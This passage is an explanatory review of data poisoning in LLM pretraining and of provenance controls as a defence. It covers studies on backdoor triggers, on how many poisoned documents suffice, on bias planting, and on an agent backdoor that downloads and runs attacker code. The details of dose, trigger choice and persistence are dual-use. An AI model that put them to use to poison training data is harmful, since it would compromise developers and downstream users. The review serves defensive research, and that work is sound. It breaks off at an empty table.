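# Can Provenance Controls Defend Web-Scale Pretraining Against Data Poisoning?

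## Pretraining corpora, poisoning and provenance controls

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict text drawn mostly from the public web. The filtered collection of text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus. Almost anyone can publish on the web and so try to get text into the corpus. Data poisoning means trying to insert text in order to change how the trained model behaves. Provenance controls, one proposed defence, are rules that admit or reject training text according to where it came from.

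Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) say in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern corpora are too large to curate manually. They note that developers have so far accepted lower-quality data in exchange for more of it, partly because models tolerate random errors well. But even a small number of deliberate errors can damage a model.

### How a web corpus is made

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, releases its models along with the data and code behind them, so its pipeline is a good one to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version in detail.

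Building a pretraining corpus starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Most of the Olmo 3 text comes from Common Crawl, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes as a non-profit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024.

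Next, a tool extracts the running text from each saved page by stripping out the HTML code and menus. The resulting plain text has no reliable mark to show whether the site's owner or a visitor wrote a given passage, so an article and the comments underneath it can become a single document with a single web address.

Rules then discard most of the collection. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. They used a language classifier to keep only English text. They then removed exact copies, next near-copies (such as the same article on two sites with different headers), and finally passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across pages. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which may not be the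 original publisher's.

| Olmo 3 web data | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| Web pages in the final training mix | 3.15 |

The drop in the last row comes from quality filtering and mixing. A quality classifier, in this case a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text, sorted the pages into 20 quality bands within each of 24 topics. The order of steps varies between pipelines, and *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model in the Olmo series, lists quality filtering before deduplication. Mixing then sets how much of each source and topic goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used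 the results to predict which mixture would work best. Within each topic, they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and left out the lowest-scoring ones. A planted page that scored well could therefore appear in the training data several times.

The training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The mix came from a larger pool of cleaned text, with 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. Some commercial developers use far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its current model series, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens.

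Some of these filters will catch some poison, but they serve other purposes. Ettinger and colleagues use theirs to improve text quality and make training more efficient. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web text to avoid model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on machine-generated text.

The Olmo 3 models continued to train on web text after pretraining on the main mix. Their next stage, called midtraining, used another 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than a fifth of this was high-quality Common Crawl text, and another 6% was multiple-choice questions that a commercial model had written from Reddit discussions. The claims in those questions may come from anonymous Reddit users even though the model chose the wording, so a provenance record has to include the original discussions to show where the claims came from.

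Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually combines instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that pretraining is more exposed to attack because its data comes uncurated from the internet, where an attacker can post, while developers usually curate their post-training data privately.

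### Poisoning and the aims behind it

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. For web text, the natural unit is the poisoned document, which someone has planted in the training data to change the model's behaviour. The number of poisoned documents is easy to confuse with the poison rate, which is the share of all training tokens that belong to those documents. The poison rate shrinks as the corpus grows, even if the number of poisoned documents stays the same.

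A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, implanted by an attacker, that appears only when the model's input contains a particular piece of text or pattern, called the trigger. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. According to NIST, backdoor attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time, because someone has to supply the trigger. This requirement is weaker for language models. Hu and colleagues used triggers that occur naturally in a victim's own requests, so their attacker had nothing to do after planting the documents. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoors.

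Other attackers may want the model to make false or slanted claims. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe an adversary who plants text so that a future model will repeat certain claims or recommendations to its users. In their experiments, the planted text favoured one of two competing companies, and they tested whether the trained model gave sentences favouring that company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped. The attack uses no trigger, so anyone who asks a relevant question can see the slant, but a developer has no list of which questions to ask.

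The remaining aim is to make the model's output worse in general. NIST's closest category is the availability attack, which disrupts a system for its users. Widespread damage should be the easiest to notice, since it would show up in routine evaluations. The categories overlap. Graf and colleagues classify a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense as degraded, and by the definition above it also has a backdoor. The distinction matters to defenders mainly because it affects what testing can find after training. When an implanted change is harder to find in the finished model, defense depends more on keeping the poisoned documents out of the training data.

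It is unclear how often attackers poison web-scale datasets in practice. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had done so, and concern about the threat is based largely on experiments in which researchers poisoned the data themselves.

### What a record of origin can establish

A provenance control admits, weights or rejects training text by its recorded origin and history rather than its content. The address blocklist in the Olmo 3 pipeline and a decision to include all of Wikipedia are both crude examples. The quality classifier scores the words on the page, so it is not a provenance control. A record of origin can support three separate claims, though people often speak of provenance as a single property that a document has or lacks. The claims differ a good deal in how hard they are to prove.

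The easiest property to verify is that the data is unchanged. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. An integrity check compares hashes to test whether the downloaded data is the same data that someone selected earlier. Carlini and colleagues recommend this check for datasets that consist only of a list of web addresses, because an attacker can change the content at an address between selection and download. Hashes can also seal a finished corpus. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a sealed release of about 805 billion tokens in 806 hashed files. Sealing makes later tampering detectable, but it can't reveal that a document was already poisoned when it was collected, because the document's hash will still match.

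Establishing who published the text is harder. The usual evidence is the web address, which identifies the host but not the author. Domain registrations also lapse, and a stranger can then buy the name and inherit its reputation. A digital signature would be better evidence because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but the key holder may not be the writer. Deduplication may also discard the original article and keep a copy from a site that reposted it.

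Many developers also train on data that others collected. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, attributes roughly 70% of the corpus to Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia releases. Such developers know about the original publishers only what the earlier builders recorded and passed on. Outsiders usually know less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Corpus size was adequately documented for 37 of them, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by domain. Of the 27 releases that made the model's weights public but gave little access to its data, five adequately described how the developer had acquired the data. The criteria cover only what developers published, so some companies that failed them may have good internal records,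 but customers and regulators cannot tell which ones do.

The most demanding claim, which source vetting has to assess, is that the publisher and everyone else able to write on its pages deserve trust. Most of the difficulty comes from the other writers. Graf and colleagues point out that many websites routinely carry text from people who neither own nor run them, especially public comments, and strangers can edit Wikipedia. A newspaper may publish carefully edited articles and unmoderated comments at the same address. Unless a developer can separate the article from the rest of the page, it can reasonably trust the page only as much as the least reliable person who can write on it.

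A document for which all three claims hold could still be harmful. An honest publisher can be mistaken, reprint a planted claim in good faith, or briefly lose control of an account. Trust in a source is also a prediction based on its past behavior, and a patient attacker can behave well for years. With backdoors, the harm may not even be visible in the document. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poisoned documents as ordinary technical prose, and the damage came from what a model learned from many such documents together. A good record of origin therefore makes poison less likely but doesn't show that a text is safe to train on. Most text of unknown authorship is presumably harmless, so a developer who rejects it all for safety loses mostly harmless data.

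### The question, and a corpus to test it on

A hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents and 10 trillion tokens, an average of 1,000 tokens per document, would be close in size to the Olmo 3 pool. A reader who spent one minute on each document would need about 83,000 working years of 2,000 hours. A poison rate of 0.1% would amount to 10 million documents of average length, which is a large campaign. But Graf and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, take 250 poisoned documents as enough to implant a backdoor, and that would be only 0.0000025% of the corpus.

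If an attack needs only a small absolute number of poisoned documents to succeed, a defender should judge a control by its recall, the share of poisoned documents it removes, together with the number that would otherwise get in. A control with 90% recall leaves 100 documents out of 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000. If the threshold for success is about 250, this control stops the smaller attack but not the larger one.

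Control over origin could be the main defence of a pretraining corpus, one layer among several, or of little practical use. The case for relying on it heavily is that, unlike content filters, it works without anyone knowing what the poison looks like. Published advice tends to favour layers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, calls for provenance techniques together with better filtering and validation of data and, probably, continual monitoring of model outputs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists provenance and data signing alongside scans for anomalies and tests for triggers. These recommendations leave open how much protection each layer can provide and which to work on next. Sceptics argue that if most of a corpus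 comes from pages that strangers can write on, and an attacker needs only a few hundred documents, then a control strict enough to keep attackers out may also keep out most of the text that the model needs.

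## How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The claim that a few hundred documents can be enough rests mainly on one study. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption large models look fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more poison. At 0.1%, the attacker needs 260 million tokens for a corpus of 260 billion, and 10 billion tokens for a corpus of 10 trillion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that, for simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker does not have to add poison in proportion to the training data.

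### The pretraining experiment

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" because a 2022 study of a model named Chinchilla found that it makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

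The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained 72 models, one for each combination of eight model-corpus pairings, three poison counts and three random seeds. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish once the trigger appears and write normally otherwise. This backdoor is practical to study because it shows up in a model that has only been pretrained. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, show up reliably only after further training for the task.

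To measure the gibberish, the team used perplexity, which describes how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues took 300 text excerpts from outside the training data and had each model continue them, once with the trigger added and once without. They then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 corresponded to text that was noticeably degraded.

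With 250 poisoned documents, every model ended training well above that mark. The last column below gives approximate values from a chart published with Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 poisoned documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
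| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of 260 billion. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the smallest was the least affected. With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes were hard to tell apart, and all ended between about 355 and 460.

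Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so 250 is the smallest number shown to work, and the true minimum may be lower. Charts of individual runs give some idea of how much lower, since the 7 and 13 billion parameter models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600 million parameter model after roughly 150 to 250. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer could safely tolerate up to 249 poisoned documents.

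An average rise in perplexity doesn't measure the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked, so these results don't translate directly into an attack success rate.

### Why more clean text did not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects. More clean text should dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples. If these effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as model and corpus grow together. Evidence from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) is consistent with the second effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared backdoors in models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. This is indirect evidence about pretraining, because the study trained only adapters, which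 are small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, though. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600 million and 2 billion parameter models on four times as much clean text without changing their size, so no gain in learning ability could offset the dilution. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. More likely, dilution has little effect to begin with. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the model sees almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing, which would directly contradict what it learned from the poisoned documents. It may still gradually forget the association.

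*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial mathematical explanation for this. It analyses a very small classifier in which an attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples and relabels them. If the classifier's internal features are fixed, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2). If the classifier can learn a new feature, training tends to produce one that detects the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must therefore become 10 times stronger with fixed features but only about 3 times stronger with a learned one. The same gap appeared in small networks trained on image datasets. This gives reason to expect that networks that learn their own features are easy to poison. It does not show that the number of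 poisoned documents needed is constant, because a smaller poisoned fraction still requires a stronger trigger even when the classifier can learn a new feature. The paper also did not test language models.

### Density, timing and further clean training

Pretraining dozens of models is expensive, so for their other pretraining tests Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing one, the 6.9 billion parameter model in the open Pythia series. Its developers had published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), so the team could add poison partway through and otherwise follow the original procedure. This time they designed the poison to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger, instead of producing gibberish. The language switch let them measure the attack success rate directly.

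The team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poisoned. A batch is the group of text sequences the model processes before each parameter update. Runs at different rates reached similar success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences. The main exception was that when poison filled more of each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned sequences in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison, so packing many poisoned sequences into one update wastes some of them.

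Another test shows how large that waste can be. The team took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from near the end, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well, regardless of how much clean text they had already seen. But each batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The two experiments planted different behaviours, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the number of poisoned documents looks like a stand-in for the number of updates that contain poison, and the two are close only when the poisoned documents are thinly spread. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned documents thinly without any effort by the attacker.

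A long stretch of clean text at the end of training weakened the attack somewhat. Souly and colleagues waited until the attack worked almost every time, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was later higher. The team had only three mixtures to compare and drew no general rule. In the model they had poisoned near the end of its training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes much more clean training than the last.

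The clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, but much of the response to the real trigger remained. The same model scored within 1 percentage point of an unpoisoned copy on eight standard benchmarks.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

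Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so researchers can do far more runs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. They varied the total amount of training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

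Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By these formulas, a hundredfold increase in data adds only about three to five poisoned examples. For the Pythia pretraining runs, the fitted formula did not depend on dataset size. They warn that other formulas could also fit, so these are better used to summarize the tested range than to extrapolate beyond it.

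Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lowering its multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed in GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. In the Llama model, the position of the poison also mattered, and spreading it evenly through training worked best. Poison placed at the end worked with 100 examples or more but not with 20, and it failed when the learning rate fell towards zero over the run. Poison placed at the start was mostly ineffective because training on the clean examples that followed removed its effect. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only when the amount of clean data changes and the rest of the training procedure stays the same.

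An attacker can need considerably more poisoned examples to teach a model a harder behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4 billion parameter agent to take a hidden harmful action under certain conditions, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently over 161 runs. They too found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

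In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthens the poison. They fine-tuned an 8 billion parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list contained the same trigger. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written by a copy without the instruction in response to requests without the trigger, the trained model answered 72% of triggered questions in German, but did not answer in German when the trigger was absent.

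Clarke and colleagues think this happens because a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot learn whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. In their account, clean examples of the same task supply the contrast, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger. Unrelated instruction data did not have this effect and weakened the attack somewhat. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues did not study pretraining, where the data includes clean text of nearly every kind, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But in pretraining too, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training on it in isolation could see no effect and wrongly conclude that the batch is safe.

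### Limits of the evidence

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, which are easy to learn and to measure. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) criticises readings of the study that overlook this difference, arguing that a gibberish backdoor does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. The agent backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted supports this caution, since it never took hold with fewer than 750 examples.

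The experiment also did not include realistic post-training. Souly and colleagues came closest with what they call simulated alignment, in which they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and in the Pythia model the rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct.

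The team also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data without filtering. A typical one was mostly random tokens, so filters like those for Olmo 3 might well have removed many of them. The figure of 250 therefore refers to documents that the model trains on, and an attacker might have to plant many more to get 250 past the filters.

By October 2026, no research preprint had surfaced that directly replicated the pretraining result or tested it on a model above 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning studies also found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but they do not confirm how many are needed in pretraining. The closest later evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data. Their attack became more successful with each increase in model size and showed no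 sign of levelling off. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take a larger training budget than they had.

### From 260 billion tokens to 10 trillion

In the hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would account for about one token in 24 million. Their experiments covered corpora from 6 to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range, so applying their result to this corpus assumes that the pattern holds over a further increase of about 38-fold.

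It also assumes that the ratio of text to model size does not matter much. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 500-billion-parameter model would use 10 trillion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same corpus would use more than 300 tokens per parameter, and the highest ratio in the experiments was about 40. If the count stayed constant partly because larger models learn better, a smaller model with very long training might need more poison. The runs with extra clean text at a fixed model size suggest otherwise, but they covered only a fourfold range.

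Modern training differs in other ways too. Souly and colleagues used dense models, which use every parameter to process each token, while many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many developers also add a midtraining stage, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison persists through it.

A defender can allow for some of this uncertainty by estimating how far off the extrapolation could be. The table assumes that an attacker needs 250 documents at 260 billion tokens and that this number grows at different rates beyond that point. The growth rules are illustrative and have no experimental support.

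| How the requirement grows above 260 billion tokens | Poisoned documents needed at 10 trillion tokens | Share of 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 250 | 0.0000025% |
| With the square root of corpus size | 1,550 | 0.000016% |
| In proportion to corpus size | 9,600 | 0.0001% |

Even if the main finding fails completely just beyond the tested range, as in the last row, an attacker would need only about one document in a million. Whether the true number is 250 or 9,600 matters a good deal for deciding how strict a control has to be, but in either case corpus size alone seems not to protect a model from a simple backdoor. For a complex behaviour in a production model, no experiment yet gives a starting number for the first row.

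The number of documents is also an imperfect measure of what an attacker needs. If planted pages were repeated sevenfold, as Olmo 3's best pages were, about 36 of them could in principle supply 250 exposures. Souly and colleagues report no test of whether repeats of one document work as well as different documents. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could simply make that page longer. In its view, attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and less by the exact number of examples required.

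### General damage depends on the poison rate

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with varying shares of poisoned tokens. For each they trained a clean model of the same design on the same token budget. Some of their poison was gibberish after a trigger and some was a switch into French, much as in the backdoor studies, but they measured something else: how well the model predicted ordinary, clean text. They defined the damage as

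Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

and found that it followed an approximate power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

The exponent a determines how much the defender gains by removing poison. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, to a hundredth if a is 2, and only to about a third if a is 0.5. Halder and colleagues found non-integer values that varied with model size and training length, so a risk calculation can't rely on a single exponent. Their largest model also had a token budget of 39.9 billion, about twice what the formula for the other sizes would give, which makes it harder to separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

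The fractional exponent surprised them because smooth losses should give a = 2. Training on a mixture amounts to minimising a weighted average of two losses, (1 − ε) times the loss on clean text plus ε times the loss on poison. If both losses are smooth, a small ε moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step. The damage should therefore grow as ε².

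Halder and colleagues attribute the exponent's departure from 2 to the many rare patterns in language that a model learns slowly. A limited training run ends before the model fully learns them, and poison most affects the parts of the model that are responsible for them. They derived this exactly for a simplified regression problem, where the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. In one example, it was 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data. Extending the result to real language models relies on assumptions that they say have yet to be established. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and leave very low rates to future experiments.

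Even so, the difference in scale is large. To poison 1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 billion poisoned tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A larger corpus does protect the model against an attack that needs a fixed percentage of the data, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents.

The difference probably comes from how much of the clean text affects the behaviour the attacker is targeting. Almost all of the corpus trains the model to write ordinary English, so the effect of poison meant to damage that ability depends on its share of the corpus. Only the poisoned documents train the model on what should follow a rare trigger. A set of documents can therefore implant a backdoor without reducing the model's general quality, as happened with the poisoned Pythia model, whose benchmark scores were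 normal.

Slanted claims without a trigger probably fall somewhere in between. By the reasoning above, their effect should depend on the planted text's share of all the text in the corpus about the same subject. A few hundred documents would be a tiny share of the millions that mention a famous company, but they could be most of the documents about an obscure one.

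## Whether the poison survives to the finished model

Most people use models that have gone through post-training as well as pretraining. If post-training reliably removed whatever an attacker had planted, a developer could tolerate a good deal of poison in the pretraining corpus and would need only weak controls on where the text came from. If it removes little, the developer has to rely mainly on those controls. Their strictness should therefore depend on how much poison it takes to affect the finished model, which may be much more than it takes to affect the model before post-training.

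### The first experiments with post-training

The 250-document experiment did not include realistic post-training. A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had put poisoned models through post-training in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then applied instruction tuning and preference training, using clean public datasets chosen to make the models helpful and safe. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in layouts taken from five existing chat models. None matched the layout the team used in post-training, because a real attacker would not know it.

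The team tested four behaviours, each in its own set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted, and grew stronger with model size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
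| Preferring one product to another, or getting a factual comparison wrong | No | Persisted as a bias towards the planted answer |

Zhang and colleagues say an attack "persisted" if the model measurably differed from an unpoisoned one after post-training, so the word covers a wide range of effects. The gibberish backdoor's effect was nearly total, while the planted beliefs changed which of two sentences had the higher probability under the model.

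The gibberish attack was the most potent of the four, so the team used it to look for the lowest effective poison rate. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, about two and a half times as much text as 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used for a similar behaviour. Post-training therefore does not seem to make the attack much harder for this simplest kind of backdoor. Every run used a corpus of the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker needs a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the corpus.

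The failed attack is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, in contrast to Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them. But the poisoned models still often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full version of these models, and they suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. A stronger model might learn to do so, so the result is weak evidence for relying on safety training.

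In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) successfully repeated two of the attacks, gibberish and prompt repetition, in a 1.5 billion parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The two attacks together made up one of ten experiments in a single training run. The paper reports their results for the pretrained model, so it supports the claim that such backdoors take hold during pretraining but adds little evidence on whether they last.

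### A backdoor that reached a working agent

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues tested a more damaging behaviour against a longer post-training process. Their target was an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. Whenever it met the trigger, it was meant to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with a poison rate of 0.1%.

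Post-training used only clean data. It began with instruction tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks and about a tenth safety examples. The next stages were preference training on 9,369 pairs and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

The team compared two triggers. One was a string that almost never occurs in normal text, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text, a file path containing a targeted company's name, which a user at that company might type on their own. The test prompts used paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. The team ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the harmful command.

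| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Ordinary text, average per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts suits an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once on a machine that uses the agent all day. It also makes the numbers look large. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of 32 would succeed with probability

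1 − (1 − p)^32.

For the 1.7 billion parameter model, p = 0.109 gives about 97%, but the measured figure was 51.9%. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain prompts and in certain training runs, while many prompts produced no harmful command in 32 tries. Both measures rise steeply with model size, so the trend is the same whichever one is used.

The large gap between the triggers is partly due to differences between the tests. Prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. Prompts with the rare string were unrelated jobs, such as searching files or checking logs, and the team had removed any that involved downloads or installation, so the rare string had to make the agent do something outside its task. Models trained without poison never produced the command on either set, so the poison caused the behaviour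 in both cases, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's wording.

Post-training did more to reveal the backdoor than to remove it. With the ordinary trigger, the 4 billion parameter model averaged 30.2% after pretraining, before it had learned the conversation format used in the test. Instruction tuning taught it the format, and the figure rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, reinforcement learning lowered the figure from 13.8% to 10.5%. A developer who tested for this backdoor right after pretraining could easily have underestimated it.

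### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

At 0.1%, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents, since Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens. They also trained models with far fewer poisoned documents, though they had the resources for only one run per setting. In the main low-dose test, they kept the 4 billion parameter model, the rare string and the corpus of 100 billion tokens. The baseline run had reached 20.0% at the full dose. The figure fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. The same prompts without the trigger gave 0%.

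A rate of 1.4% over 32 attempts corresponds to about 0.07% per attempt, which would be worthless for an attack on one particular person. Across 1,000 triggered attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about even if the attempts were independent, but the clustering makes that doubtful. The result is still far weaker than a reader might expect from the 250-document experiment, even though 2,500 of these short documents contain slightly more text than 250 of that experiment's long ones.

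The main runs cannot show whether the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because every model trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. A smaller set of runs used a different corpus for each model size. The table combines these runs with the low-dose runs of the 4 billion parameter model. All results shown are for the rare string, after post-training was complete.

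| Model and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
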